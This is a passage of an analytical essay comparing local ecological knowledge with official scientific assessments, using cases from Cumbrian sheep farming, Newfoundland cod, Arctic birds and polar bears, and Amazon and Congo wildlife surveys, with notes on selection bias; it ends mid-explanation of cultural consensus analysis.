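Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete half the caesium in their bodies about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 that took in no more would drop below the limit in about a week, and to around 450 in three. The calculation was correct, but the lambs kept taking in more caesium. Officials had assumed that it would bind to the soil and stay out of new grass, as it does in lowland clay.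 Upland soils are mostly acid and peaty, and caesium in them stays available to plant roots, so it passed from soil to grass to sheep year after year. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

The farmers had not predicted this and had no special knowledge of how caesium behaves in peat, but they were right about sheep and grazing. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed them at length for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Officials had advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium went down. Every hill farmer knew that there was very little valley grass and that the flock would need it later. One farmer said the lambs would turn it into a desert in days.

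The farmers also objected to how scientists tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The scientists wanted to know whether spreading it on the ground would keep caesium out of the sheep, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that hill sheep roam over open land and lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly dropped the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

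Officials may have ignored good scientific advice as well as the farmers. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how caesium behaves in upland soil and had said so to the government at the time, but that physicists' ways of thinking dominated its advisory bodies. Earlier research on peat had looked at how deeply material washes into it and how it erodes, but not at whether caesium in it stays chemically mobile. The official advisers filled that gap with results from clay.

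The farmers were not clearly right about everything. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the coast where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same hills. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 identified the source, because it was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in older material from Sellafield. Officials later conceded that only around half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right to doubt that Chernobyl explained all of it, although the share from Sellafield is not clear from that figure. One farmer thought that steam from the plant's cooling towers carried contamination to the places where it touched the hills. Wynne calls this idea "apparently unfounded", though he adds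 that low cloud and mist can deposit caesium directly.

After the Chernobyl accident, more than 9,000 British farms and four million sheep were initially under restriction. Most farms in England and Wales were free of restrictions by 1990, but 26 years after the accident The Independent counted 334 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria that were still restricted. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012. By then the Food Standards Agency had concluded that they were out of proportion to a very low risk. It had stopped relying on the fixed limit for meat and had instead estimated the dose that someone who ate a lot of lamb would receive. The restrictions lasted 26 years partly because caesium stays in peat for a long time and partly because the government kept its original rule for so long.

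### Newfoundland cod

In the 1980s inshore fishers in Newfoundland warned that the northern cod, then one of the world's great fish stocks, was in trouble. They worked from small boats with traps, lines and nets, and caught cod that came to the coast in summer. By the middle of the decade many of them were catching fewer and smaller fish, and they blamed the large trawlers that worked offshore in winter. Canadian government scientists believed the stock was still growing. In 1986 an association of inshore fishers hired three biologists at Memorial University, who concluded that the government was overestimating the stock.

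The official estimates drew on research surveys and on the trawlers' catch rates, meaning the weight of cod a trawler caught per hour of fishing. Catch rates indicate the size of a stock only if boats stay equally good at finding fish:

catch per hour = efficiency of the boats × size of the stock

If a fish stock halves while the boats become twice as efficient, the catch per hour stays the same. Something like this happened with cod off Newfoundland. Trawlers kept filling their nets as the stock shrank, because skippers had better equipment and more experience of the grounds, and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. Government scientists sharply reduced their estimate of the stock in 1989, but ministers were slow to cut quotas. In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the government did not formally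 end it until 2024.

Officials had a reasonable explanation for the poor catches near shore. Cod avoid very cold water, so in a cold year fewer of them come to the coast even if the stock is healthy. A drop in inshore catches was therefore weaker evidence of a decline than it seemed to local people. The catches were also hard to turn into an index of the stock's size, because the fishers used many kinds of gear and few recorded how long they had fished.

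The fishers did not agree among themselves either, so an advisor that decided in 1986 to believe them would still have had to choose which ones to believe. Trawler skippers also knew their grounds well, and they judged from what they saw that there were plenty of cod. Their catch rates were the data that misled the government. Inshore fishers disagreed about the cause of the decline too, and some blamed seals, foreign fleets or the nets their neighbours used.

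### Franklin's lost expedition

Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 with two ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, to look for a sea route through the Arctic. All 129 men who sailed on into the ice died. In 1854 the explorer John Rae brought back the first real news of them. Inuit had told him that some winters earlier about forty white men had been seen dragging a boat south, and that Inuit had later found bodies. Rae concluded from their account of the bodies and the contents of the cooking pots that the last survivors had eaten their dead. He also bought silver spoons and forks that had belonged to the officers.

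Charles Dickens attacked the story in his magazine *Household Words*. Some of his objections were fair. Rae's informants had not seen the bodies themselves, Rae had spoken to them through an interpreter, and animals might have damaged the corpses. But Dickens also argued that nobody should take the word of "savages" and suggested that the Inuit might have murdered the men. This is close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

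Cut marks on the men's bones settled the question of cannibalism. In the 1990s the anthropologist Anne Keenleyside and colleagues examined the remains of at least eleven men from a site on King William Island and found these marks on about a quarter of the bones. The marks were consistent with people removing flesh with metal blades. In 2024 researchers used DNA to identify one cut-marked jaw as belonging to James Fitzjames, the captain of *Erebus*.

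The ships took longer to find. Inuit had told several nineteenth-century searchers that one ship sank off the west side of the Adelaide Peninsula, well south of where the crews had abandoned both. That testimony narrowed the search for *Erebus*, which Canadian archaeologists found in that area in 2014. A search crew found *Terror* in a bay of King William Island in 2016, after Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk from nearby Gjoa Haven, told them about a large piece of wood he had seen sticking out of the ice there a few years earlier.

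The Inuit testimony was harder to use than it looks now. Searchers heard it through interpreters and over decades, events at different places were mixed together, and outsiders could not always match the place names to a map. Historians who trusted the testimony still disagreed about where to look. The Inuit were right about cannibalism and about a ship in the south, but someone reading all the accounts in 1900 could not have known exactly which parts were accurate.

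### The smong story on Simeulue

On 26 December 2004 a huge earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed well over 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The northern tip of Simeulue, an Indonesian island, is about 40 km from the earthquake's epicentre. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006) report in *Smong* that the tsunami killed seven of the island's 78,128 people.

Islanders tell a story about a tsunami in 1907, which they call *smong*, "the ocean coming onto the land". In some versions it killed up to 70% of the population and left bodies in the tops of coconut trees. The story's rule is to run for the hills if the ground shakes hard for more than about a minute. Every survivor McAdoo and colleagues interviewed on the island knew it. In Langi, a village of about 800 people in the north, the wave arrived eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 m high and left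 only concrete foundations, but nobody died.

This case fits the others only loosely, because officials had failed to prepare for a tsunami but had not told the islanders to stay where they were. The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, and government agencies had made no plans to evacuate the coast even though large tsunamis had struck Indonesia before. A warning system would have helped people in Sri Lanka or Somalia, who had hours before the waves arrived. It would have been useless in Langi, because analysing the data takes at least ten minutes and the tsunami arrived sooner.

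The figure of seven comes from local officials. A UN office counted 35 deaths on the island from the earthquake and tsunami together, 22 of them in a district whose main town the tsunami did not reach. Even if the tsunami caused all 35 deaths, it killed about one islander in 2,200. In Jantang, on the mainland, the first wave arrived 20 minutes after the shaking and by some reports killed well over half of about 10,000 people. None of the four survivors interviewed there had known that an earthquake could mean a tsunami.

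The two places probably differed in more than the story. Simeulue has high ground close to the shore, and its communities are isolated and close-knit. Jantang was in the middle of a war between the Indonesian army and separatist rebels. People there took the noise of the sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did when they heard shooting. McAdoo and colleagues think that even people who recognised the danger might have hesitated to run into hills where the rebels were known to be. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how many lives the story saved, although it is hard to see how everyone in Langi could have survived without it.

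People usually learn poorly from rare events, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein give. The 1907 tsunami was an exception because the outcome was so plain that one experience was enough. The rule is also worth following even if it doesn't predict tsunamis reliably. An unnecessary run uphill takes an hour or two, while staying put in front of a real tsunami is usually fatal, so the islanders would do well to run even if most strong earthquakes brought no wave.

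### Why the cases give no success rate

These cases show that officials can't safely ignore what local people report, but an advisor can't use them to estimate how often local people are right when the two sides disagree, because nobody picked the cases at random. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that disputes in which local knowledge did better than expert accounts have become "favored sites" for research, and that most of this research is case studies. Researchers have less reason to write about disputes in which the officials were right, because those are less surprising.

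The effect can be large. Suppose local people and officials disagree 200 times and the local people are right in 60 of them, or 30%. Researchers write up half of the local successes but only one in twenty of the failures. The literature then contains 30 successes and seven failures, and a reader who took it at face value would think local people were right 81% of the time. Had they really been right 70% of the time, the literature would show 96%. In general:

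odds in the literature = true odds × (chance of writing up a success ÷ chance of writing up a failure)

The ratio in brackets is 10 in this invented example. Nobody knows the ratio for real disputes, so a reader cannot calculate the true rate from the published cases.

Selection also happens within a single case, because local people make many claims and whoever tells the story afterwards tends to remember the ones that came true. North Slope Borough's page lists four things that whalers told biologists about bowheads: that whales migrate under the ice, that some spend the summer near Barrow, that the spring migration comes in three groups, and that most whales pass west of St. Lawrence Island. Surveys supported all four, but that record is less impressive if people checked twenty other claims that the page leaves out. Wynne's study is more useful here because he was studying trust, and so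 recorded the farmers' theory about the cooling towers along with their warning about the fences. Huntington, who wants scientists to make more use of traditional knowledge, says that it is sometimes wrong.

The same bias can also favour officials, because a government agency that reviews its own decisions may remember the rumours it was right to ignore. To estimate how often either side is right, somebody would have to list the disputes before anyone knew the answers and then follow up every one.

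## Cases where local knowledge was wrong or incomplete

*Can Local Ecological Knowledge Contribute to Wildlife Management?* (2005), by the biologists Grant Gilchrist, Mark Mallory and Flemming Merkel, compared what Inuit in Arctic Canada and Greenland said about four populations of marine birds with what biologists had found. The Inuit reports were a good guide to three of the populations and a poor guide to the fourth. Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often local knowledge is right, but they suggest when to expect mistakes.

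### Eiders, ivory gulls and murres

The common eiders of Hudson Bay, a kind of sea duck, stay there all winter and feed in patches of open water among the ice. Inuit hunters from Sanikiluaq, a village on the Belcher Islands, reported that large numbers had died in the winter of 1991–92, when the open water froze. When biologists counted nests on the islands in 1997, they found about 75% fewer than in the late 1980s. Hunters in west Greenland had also noticed fewer eiders, and nest counts there fell by about 80% between the 1960s and about 2000.

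The ivory gull is an Arctic scavenger that nests far from any village. For *Local Ecological Knowledge of Ivory Gull Declines in Arctic Canada* (2003), Mallory, Gilchrist and colleagues asked residents of three communities about the bird. People in Grise Fiord and Resolute Bay agreed that they saw far fewer gulls than 25 years earlier, while accounts from Arctic Bay were less consistent. These sightings alone couldn't show whether the population had fallen or the gulls had only stopped visiting villages. Biologists who surveyed the colonies in 2002 and 2003 found about 80% fewer birds than in the early 1980s.

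Thick-billed murres, which nest in crowded colonies on sea cliffs, had also declined in west Greenland. Hunters there knew that there were fewer birds but were mistaken about the reason. According to *The Time of the Most Polar Bears* (Dowsley and Wenzel, 2008), most of the hunters blamed local disturbance or overhunting elsewhere. They did not consider that the birds had nowhere else to live, or that many settlements, including their own, were contributing to the decline. A murre lays one egg a year and takes several years to start breeding, so colonies recover slowly. Gilchrist and colleagues thought that the hunters did not know how the birds moved around the region or how the number killed compared with the number hatched.

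The people of Sanikiluaq live beside the eiders all year and saw them die, but no hunter in Greenland could observe the murres' whole range or add up the kill from every settlement.

Ryan Brook and Stephane McLachlan objected that Gilchrist and colleagues had used science to "test" local knowledge without discussing its own weaknesses. They pointed to disputes over bowhead whales and caribou in which local people had seemed unreliable until scientists corrected their own surveys. Gilchrist and Mallory defended the comparison in *Comparing Expert-Based Science With Local Ecological Knowledge: What Are We Afraid Of?* (2007).

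Arithmetic gives the objection some support. Suppose hunters are right 80% of the time about whether a population has declined, biologists are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two will agree in 74% of cases, so a study that treats the biologists as always right will put the hunters' accuracy at 74% instead of 80%. When the two disagree, the biologists will be right only 69% of the time. But this does not make the hunters' explanation for the murres correct, because birds that had merely been driven away by disturbance would have needed somewhere to go.

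In *Constructing confidence*, Davis and Ruddle (2010) think that testing local claims is compatible with respect and can help the people who make them. In New Zealand, researchers checked Maori knowledge of fisheries against biological research and the records of early European voyages, and that knowledge then served as legal evidence for restoring Maori fishing rights. Brook later complained that Davis and Ruddle had mistaken a caution about how to test local knowledge for a claim that it cannot be wrong. Davis and Ruddle (2013) replied in *A plea for empowerment through rational scepticism*, repeating that worthwhile research has to be sceptical. Brook also wanted researchers to examine local knowledge closely, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to examine the science as closely.

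### More polar bears, or more bears in sight?

Inuit and biologists have disagreed about polar bears for about twenty years. According to COSEWIC's *Polar Bear (Ursus maritimus)* (2018), an assessment by Canada's advisory committee on endangered wildlife, Aboriginal knowledge indicated stable or growing numbers in all 13 of the country's management areas, but scientific evidence suggested a decline in three southern areas, where the sea ice is shrinking and the bears are thinner and less productive.

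The disagreement affects how many bears Inuit may hunt. In January 2005 the territory of Nunavut raised the yearly quota for western Hudson Bay from 47 bears to 56 because Inuit reported more bears. The last survey had pointed to about 1,200. Dowsley and Wenzel explain that hunters thought they could take nine more a year, which would require a population of 1,400, so officials adopted that figure as the population size.

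Later surveys did not support that figure. The Polar Bear Technical Committee (2025), which reports to Canada's wildlife administrators, publishes scientific and Indigenous assessments side by side. It lists the western Hudson Bay population as "increased" according to Indigenous knowledge and "likely declined" according to science. The latest estimate, from an aerial survey in 2021, is 618 bears, with a range of 425 to 899.

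More bears can come near villages while the population shrinks. All the ice in Hudson Bay melts in summer, which forces the bears ashore, where they find little to eat and live mainly off their fat, as the IUCN/SSC Polar Bear Specialist Group's *2024 Status Report* (2024) explains. The ice now breaks up earlier in spring than it did in the 1970s, so the bears have less time to hunt seals and a longer fast. Around Churchill, Manitoba, people met more bears in years when the ice broke up early. Sightings therefore depend on where the bears are as well as how many there are:

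sightings = number of bears × share of them that come near people

Suppose an area has 1,000 bears and 5% of them come near a village each year, so people see 50. If the population falls to 800 but the share rises to 10%, people will see 80. The villagers would be right that more bears were coming near the village, but wrong if they concluded that the population had grown. Government scientists made much the same mistake about Newfoundland cod when they relied on trawlers' catch rates.

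The decline in western Hudson Bay is also less certain than the official figure suggests, because bears cross the boundary with the southern Hudson Bay population. NWMB (2024), the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board, reports that research on this movement helps to explain the low count in 2021. Putting the two populations together makes the recent drop disappear:

| Aerial surveys | Western Hudson Bay | Southern Hudson Bay | Total |
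|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 1,030 | 943 | 1,973 |
| 2016 | 842 | 780 | 1,622 |
| 2021 | 618 | 1,003 | 1,621 |

The official 2021 estimate for southern Hudson Bay is 1,119, but it comes from a newer method; the estimate comparable with 2016 is 1,003. Each estimate could be off by a quarter or more, but the total is 18% lower than in 2011–12, and surveyors in western Hudson Bay found significantly fewer adult females and young bears in 2021 than ten years before. A decline since 2011 is therefore more likely than not, but the western figures alone overstate it.

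Inuit and scientists may also have different periods in mind. From the 1930s to the 1960s, Inuit on that coast rarely met polar bears. Scientists agree that numbers probably rose in the 1960s and 1970s, after a fur-trading post closed, soldiers left Churchill and Manitoba ended hunting. One survey programme then found a fall from 1,194 bears in 1987 to 935 in 2004. There could easily be more bears now than in 1960 and fewer than in 1987.

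Genetic evidence fits that longer history. *Signals of ecological decline and increasing genomic inbreeding in Western Hudson Bay* (Garroway, 2026) found increasing inbreeding among 533 bears, mostly because they shared ancestors about 3 to 16 generations back. That period overlaps with the unregulated hunting of the twentieth century, so hunters may have greatly reduced the population before biologists began counting it.

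In Davis Strait, between Greenland and Canada, surveys supported Inuit reports of an increase in polar bears. The Technical Committee lists the long-term scientific trend as "likely increased". The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Results of Davis Strait (DS) 2017-2018 polar bear study* gives 2,158 bears for 2005–07 and 2,015 for 2017–18. Some of that slight fall may have been deliberate. Inuit worried that so many bears were harming seals and bird colonies, local managers in Nunavut wanted fewer bears, and quotas went up. Kylee Dunham, a quantitative ecologist, told The Wildlife Society that the population "is doing fairly well, all things considered".

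Scientists made the bigger mistake in Baffin Bay. They projected that heavy hunting had cut the polar bear population from 2,074 in the 1990s to about 1,550 by 2005. In interviews that year, 39 of 46 Inuit said there were more bears, and nobody said there were fewer. A 2012–13 survey estimated 2,826 bears, with a range of 2,059 to 3,593. Growing from 1,550 to 2,826 in that time would have required an increase of about 8% a year despite hunting, which is implausibly fast for such a slow breeder.

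The Technical Committee concluded that the survey in the 1990s had missed bears, so the two surveys can't show whether the population grew. Inuit were right to doubt the low projection, but the surveys have not confirmed an increase. COSEWIC warns that, in general, a change between two estimates may only correct an earlier miscount.

The 39 interviews were also not independent of each other. At a meeting in the Baffin Bay village of Clyde River, an elder said, "I think that there's a decrease in polar bears", but did not want everyone to believe it, because it contradicted Inuit knowledge. Dowsley and Wenzel add that Inuit generally avoid contradicting each other, and that local politicians often turned individual observations into an official group opinion. An advisor that reads "Inuit report more bears" cannot tell how many people withheld a different opinion.

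### Drought without less rain

Farmers and herders in northern Ethiopia told the researcher Elisabeth Meze-Hausken that rainfall had declined in their lifetimes and that they had lost the spring rains. In *Contrasting Climate Variability and Meteorological Drought with Perceived Drought and Climate Change in Northern Ethiopia* (2004), she compared their accounts with weather station records and found no matching decline.

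One possible explanation is that people needed more rain than before. A farmer without a rain gauge judges the rain by whether the crops and animals get enough water. The same amount of rain may no longer be enough if there are more people and animals to support, if eroded soil holds less water, or if farmers switch to crops that need more water.

Suppose a district gets 600 mm of rain in an average year, with a standard deviation of 120 mm, and that yearly totals follow a bell curve. If the crops need 450 mm, they will run short in about one year in nine. If their need rises to 550 mm, they will run short in one year in three. A farmer would then experience drought three times as often with no change in rainfall, and would be right that there is too little water but wrong to conclude that rainfall has declined.

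The weather stations could also have missed a real change. A mountain storm can soak one valley and leave the next one dry, and a few stations cannot record what fell on every farm. Yearly totals don't show when the rain fell, and a late start to the rains or a dry fortnight in the growing season can ruin a crop even in a year with normal rainfall.

Rainfall also varies so much from year to year that a modest trend is hard to detect. If yearly totals typically vary by 20% around the average, a 10% decline over thirty years would produce a statistically significant trend at a single station only about one time in eight. A 30% decline would do so about two times in three, and would very likely be detected if there were records from several stations. The records are therefore fairly good evidence against a large decline across the region, but not against a small or local one.

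An advisor should believe a farmer there who says that crops fail for lack of water more often than they used to, but it should be less sure of the farmer's explanation. If the soil has changed, terracing or improving the soil may help more than waiting for wetter years.

### What fishers remember as normal

The farmers compared the present with the past they remembered, which varies with a person's age. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly proposed that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

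In *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish had declined steeply over about 60 years. Fishers aged 55 or more named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as fishers aged 30 or less. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had once been common or that waters close to shore had been productive.

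Part of the gap would exist even if the fish had never declined. Someone who has fished for forty years has had more chances of an exceptional day, and has seen more sites go bad, than someone who has fished for five. Old people may also remember the good days better than the ordinary ones. But those effects probably cannot explain a 25-fold difference, and other evidence shows that the fish did decline.

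A young fisher who tells an advisor that grouper numbers are normal could therefore be honest and well informed about this year's catch. The advisor would learn more by asking fishers of several generations what they caught, where and in which years. It should also look for old logbooks, photographs or market records, because people were fishing the Gulf long before even the oldest fishers began.

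### Game that returns

Some mistaken beliefs are about why animals become scarce. In *Grateful Prey* (1993), the anthropologist Robert Brightman examined one held by the Rock Cree of northern Manitoba and other Algonquian-speaking peoples of Canada's northern forest. They believed that animals give themselves to hunters who treat them with respect, for example by keeping their bones away from dogs, and that these animals are later reborn. Brightman concluded from historical records that hunters had once thought they could kill any number of animals without reducing the future supply, as long as they treated them properly. In his reading, people began to limit the kill to conserve game only after the fur trade had made animals scarce.

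In *The Ecological Indian* (1999), Shepard Krech challenged the stereotype of Native Americans as natural conservationists. Beaver became scarce across much of the region during the fur trade, and he argued that respecting animals did not necessarily mean killing fewer of them.

Other anthropologists dispute this reading. Harvey Feit, who worked with Cree hunters in Quebec, found that they rested hunting grounds so that the animals could recover, and that they considered it disrespectful to kill too many. Fikret Berkes recorded what Cree elders at Chisasibi said in the 1980s, after young hunters had shot caribou recklessly. The elders said that hunters with new repeating rifles had slaughtered caribou around 1910, and that the herds had then stayed away for decades. The young hunters were more restrained the next winter. If respect includes restraint, the belief that respected animals return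 is much less dangerous.

Brightman's claim was about an earlier period and allowed for later change, so the modern practice does not refute it. The scarcity of beaver also does not prove what hunters believed, because a trapper who knows that beaver are running out may still take the last ones if a rival would otherwise get them. The early records come largely from traders and missionaries, who had reasons to describe hunters as wasteful. The decline of the beaver is well established, but it is less certain that most hunters acted on a belief that killing never depletes game.

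If people did hold the belief, it could easily have lasted. Suppose a valley has 1,000 beaver that increase by 20% a year before hunting. Hunters who take 150 a year will see the beaver return every year, as they expect. If the fur trade leads them to take 300, hardly any beaver will be left after six years. Generations of hunting at the lower rate would not have warned them of the collapse. People could also blame a shortage on somebody's disrespect, much as they can blame a useless remedy's failure on the patient.

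### Where the mistakes came from

Much the same causes of error recur in these cases, and scientists are subject to all of them:

| Cause | Local people | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow view | Murre hunters in Greenland could not see the whole region. | In the 1980s, biologists searched for Baffin Bay's bears only near the coast in spring and estimated 300 to 600. |
| Memory | Young Gulf fishers did not know how many fish there had been. | Bear counts in western Hudson Bay started after the population had probably already grown. |
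| A changed environment | Ethiopian farmers may have needed more rain than before. | Projections for western Hudson Bay assumed that bears bred as well as they had when the ice lasted longer. |
| A wrong cause for a right observation | Murre hunters blamed disturbance and distant hunting. | Canadian officials blamed cold water for poor inshore cod catches. |
| Interest in the outcome | Hunters who report more bears may get a larger quota. | Company-funded drug trials seldom reach unfavourable conclusions. |

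Scientists are more prone to some of these mistakes than others. Written records protect them fairly well against bad memory, but only back to the year the records start. Scientists can also survey a wider area than any hunter can, as long as they have funding for aircraft. But a survey lasts only a few weeks, so local residents see more of events such as what happened to the eiders in one bad winter. Records help less when the environment changes, because a long series of measurements can make scientists more confident in a relationship that no longer holds.

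Self-interest is the hardest cause to assess because people seldom admit to it. Davis and Ruddle quote the marine biologist Robert Johannes, who warned that some Indigenous people had adopted environmental rhetoric and were tempted to use it to influence decisions. Johannes also described politicians in the Pacific islands who plundered their islands' resources and told critics this was traditional custom. Governments have interests too, and Feit (1998) argues in *Reflections on local knowledge and wildlife resource management* that the interests of state institutions decisively shape how wildlife professionals use local knowledge.

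When a claim comes from someone with an interest in it, an advisor should ask for independent evidence but should not assume the claim is false. Inuit hunters had much the same interest in reporting more bears in Davis Strait as in western Hudson Bay, and surveys supported their reports in Davis Strait.

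## Field studies that compare or combine local reports and scientific surveys

Most of the disputes over whales, bears and seabirds concern a single species, and people wrote about them because there was a disagreement. A fairer comparison would set local reports against surveys for many species, including ones that nobody argues about. Braga-Pereira, Morcatty and colleagues (2022) did this for 91 species at 18 sites in the Brazilian and Peruvian Amazon, in *Congruence of local ecological knowledge (LEK)-based methods and line-transect surveys*.

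### Interviews and transects in the Amazon

For the survey, pairs of observers walked 9,221 km of line transects between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. At least one observer in each pair was local. The index of abundance was the number of animals seen per kilometre.

In the interviews, 291 villagers looked at colour pictures of the species expected in their area and scored the abundance of each as 0 (absent), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The researchers found these villagers by asking each interviewee to recommend someone else who knew about animals. They then measured how closely people in the same village agreed. Everyone scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers counted as high consensus.

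Overall, observers saw more of the species that villagers scored highly. This held for animals active by day, large or small, solitary or social, in both flooded and upland forest. It also held for moderately hunted species. The two methods did not agree significantly about nocturnal species or species that nobody hunts. The paper's summary reports agreement for "game species", but there was none for the most heavily hunted ones. Braga-Pereira and colleagues suggest that those animals hide from people, and that hunters judge their numbers partly from tracks, droppings and calls, which transect counts usually leave out.

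The observers also missed many animals. In about 40% of cases they never saw a species at a site where earlier studies had placed it, and in another 40% they saw fewer than one animal per 10 km. Villagers mostly gave these species medium or high scores. No observer saw a porcupine or either of two kinds of sloth, although everyone interviewed about these animals said they were present.

The agreement for individual species is weaker than it sounds. Of 54 species or groups of similar species, 30 showed a significant positive correlation between the two methods and two showed a negative one. But the researchers counted any correlation above 0.113 as significant because they had about 300 interviews. A correlation that small accounts for about 1% of the variation. All the interviewees in a village share a single transect figure for each species, so there were at most 18 independent comparisons.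 With 18, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The main analysis, which covered all the species together, did allow for differences between sites.

### Was local knowledge "more accurate"?

The British Ecological Society headlined its press release about the study *Ecological knowledge of local populations more accurate than 10 years of conventional scientific monitoring*. The society repeats this claim in the opening text, but then reports that the two methods gave similar estimates, which made local knowledge as reliable as the standard methods, and that local knowledge was "far more powerful" for some species that observers rarely see on transects. The figure of ten years is also wrong, because the fieldwork lasted from 2011 to 2017. Another item on the society's website says more cautiously that elusive species would probably need transects, interviews and further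 methods.

The main problem with the headline is that the study only compared two methods with each other. The methods could share a mistake even where they agree, and when they disagree, researchers would need a third source of evidence to find out which is wrong.

Earlier studies provided some evidence of that kind about which species were present, since they had recorded all 91 in the areas where the researchers asked about them. So when the observers saw no sloths, their method had almost certainly missed them. But the interviews were an easy test, because someone who answered "present" to every picture would have been right nearly every time.

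The "absent" answers are more informative. When a villager said that a species was absent, the observers had not seen it either in 90% of cases, compared with about 40% of cases overall. The villagers' answers therefore distinguished species that were easy to find from those that were not.

Earlier research had found a greater mass of animals in seasonally flooded forests than in upland ones. The transects showed a difference in the same direction, but the interviews showed none, which counts against them as a measure of abundance. Braga-Pereira and colleagues think that villagers judged "high" by what was normal where they lived, so a score of 3 in one village might mean fewer animals than a score of 2 in another. They recommend the scale for tracking changes within one place and consider it less reliable for comparing places. The word "common" presents the same problem, so an advisor that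 is told tapirs are common around a village should ask how many people have seen one this month.

The researchers estimate that the transects cost $161,368, including travel, food and wages, and that the interviews would cost $1,700. The interview estimate covers only the wages of two interviewers for one day in each of 17 villages. It leaves out travel and the time the researchers had already spent earning people's trust. Interviews are certainly much cheaper, but probably by a factor of less than 95.

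### Camera traps in Peru and the Congo Basin

In *Who is the expert?*, Zayonc and Coomes (2022) compared local reports with a scientific survey in one village on the Napo River in Peru. Members of 37 households said which of 31 species lived within two hours of the village. The survey used 12 camera traps, which photograph passing animals, for about six weeks. Local assistants also walked a 4.5 km transect ten times and made five trips along a stream.

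The survey recorded 20 of the 31 species. Hunters reported 18.9 of those 20 on average and non-hunters 18.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The reliability of villagers' reports also depends on how often people report animals that are not there. About 93% of households said a typical recorded species was present, and about 59% said the same of a typical unrecorded species. If the survey had been right every time, a household's report that a species was present would have multiplied the odds that it was there by only about 1.6, while a report that it was absent would have cut those odds to about a sixth.

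The survey missed white-lipped peccaries, which 76% of households had reported. In the last week of fieldwork, a herd of about 80 came through the village to cross the river. The households' true rate of false reports must therefore be lower than 59%, though nobody knows how much lower. Some households also failed to report animals that were present. Cameras photographed tapirs near the village, but 38% of households said there were none within two hours.

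*Comparison of local ecological knowledge versus camera trapping to establish terrestrial wildlife baselines* (van Vliet, Rovero and colleagues, 2023) describes a study around Yangambi, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers asked 234 hunters when they had last come across each species and had them point to the place on a map divided into squares about 4 km wide. They measured each species' abundance by the number of hunters who had seen it recently. They also set up 71 camera traps in the same forests, but only 59 worked. The others broke or had their memory cards stolen.

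Together, the hunters and cameras recorded 24 species of ground-dwelling mammal. The hunters reported 22 and the cameras photographed 16. Among the 14 that both recorded, species with more recent sightings also tended to appear in more photographs, with a correlation of 0.62. The hunters reported bushpigs in 37 of 58 squares, while only nine cameras photographed one.

Cameras later photographed four of the eight species that only hunters had reported in the same forests. This is stronger evidence that the hunters were reliable than agreement at a single time would be, because they made their reports before anyone could check them. The cameras did not photograph forest buffalo, okapi or leopard. Van Vliet and colleagues think the cameras missed these animals, and the researchers had witnessed a hunt for two buffalo. The okapi and the leopard remain in doubt, although few people would mistake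 either for another animal. The cameras also recorded two species that the hunters had not reported. They photographed chimpanzees and baboons in only a few places, which did not match the squares where hunters had reported them.

The hunters may have done better simply because they spent more time in the forest. The cameras ran for 2,806 camera-days. If each hunter spent five to ten days a month in the forest over the 16 months that the interviews covered, the hunters together spent roughly 19,000 to 37,000 days there. They also went looking for animals, including in marshes and along streams where there were few cameras. In a forest where nobody hunts, cameras could easily do better than local reports.

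Van Vliet and colleagues judge interviews cheaper than cameras because a researcher only has to travel to the villages, while cameras have to be bought, imported, set up and collected, and somebody has to go through the photographs. They give no cost figures.

### Comparisons in more places

For *A multicountry assessment of tropical resource monitoring by local communities* (2014), Finn Danielsen and colleagues had local people and scientists use the same method to survey 34 forest sites in Madagascar, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Tanzania. The surveys covered 63 kinds of plant and animal and five kinds of resource use or disturbance, and the two groups' results were very similar. This is good evidence that people without degrees can count animals as well as scientists can. The study did not test what local people already knew from experience, so it gives little reason to believe or doubt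 someone who says from memory that monkeys have become scarce.

*Pervasive Indigenous and local knowledge of tropical wild species* describes a much larger survey of 4,000 households in 235 communities of the Peruvian Amazon. The researchers compared people's reports of game, timber and fish with satellite maps of land cover, which they used as a proxy for each species' habitat. Knowledge that matched the maps was widespread among men and women, young and old, and Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. People who fished or cut timber did better than others on fish and timber, but hunters did no better than non-hunters on game, as in the village on the Napo. However, the maps are a weak check on reports of game, because hunting can deplete the animals in a forest without changing its land cover.

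### When villagers agree with each other

Surveys are expensive, so it would be useful to judge interviews from the answers alone. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus analysis in the 1980s to attempt this. It estimates how much each person knows without using an answer key.

The method assumes that people either know an answer or guess, much like the either-reliable-or-random source in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Suppose hunter A knows a share *a* of the answers and hunter B knows a share *b*. If they learned separately, they will both know the answer to *a* × *b* of the questions. They will also agree on some others by luck, and the analyst subtracts that part:

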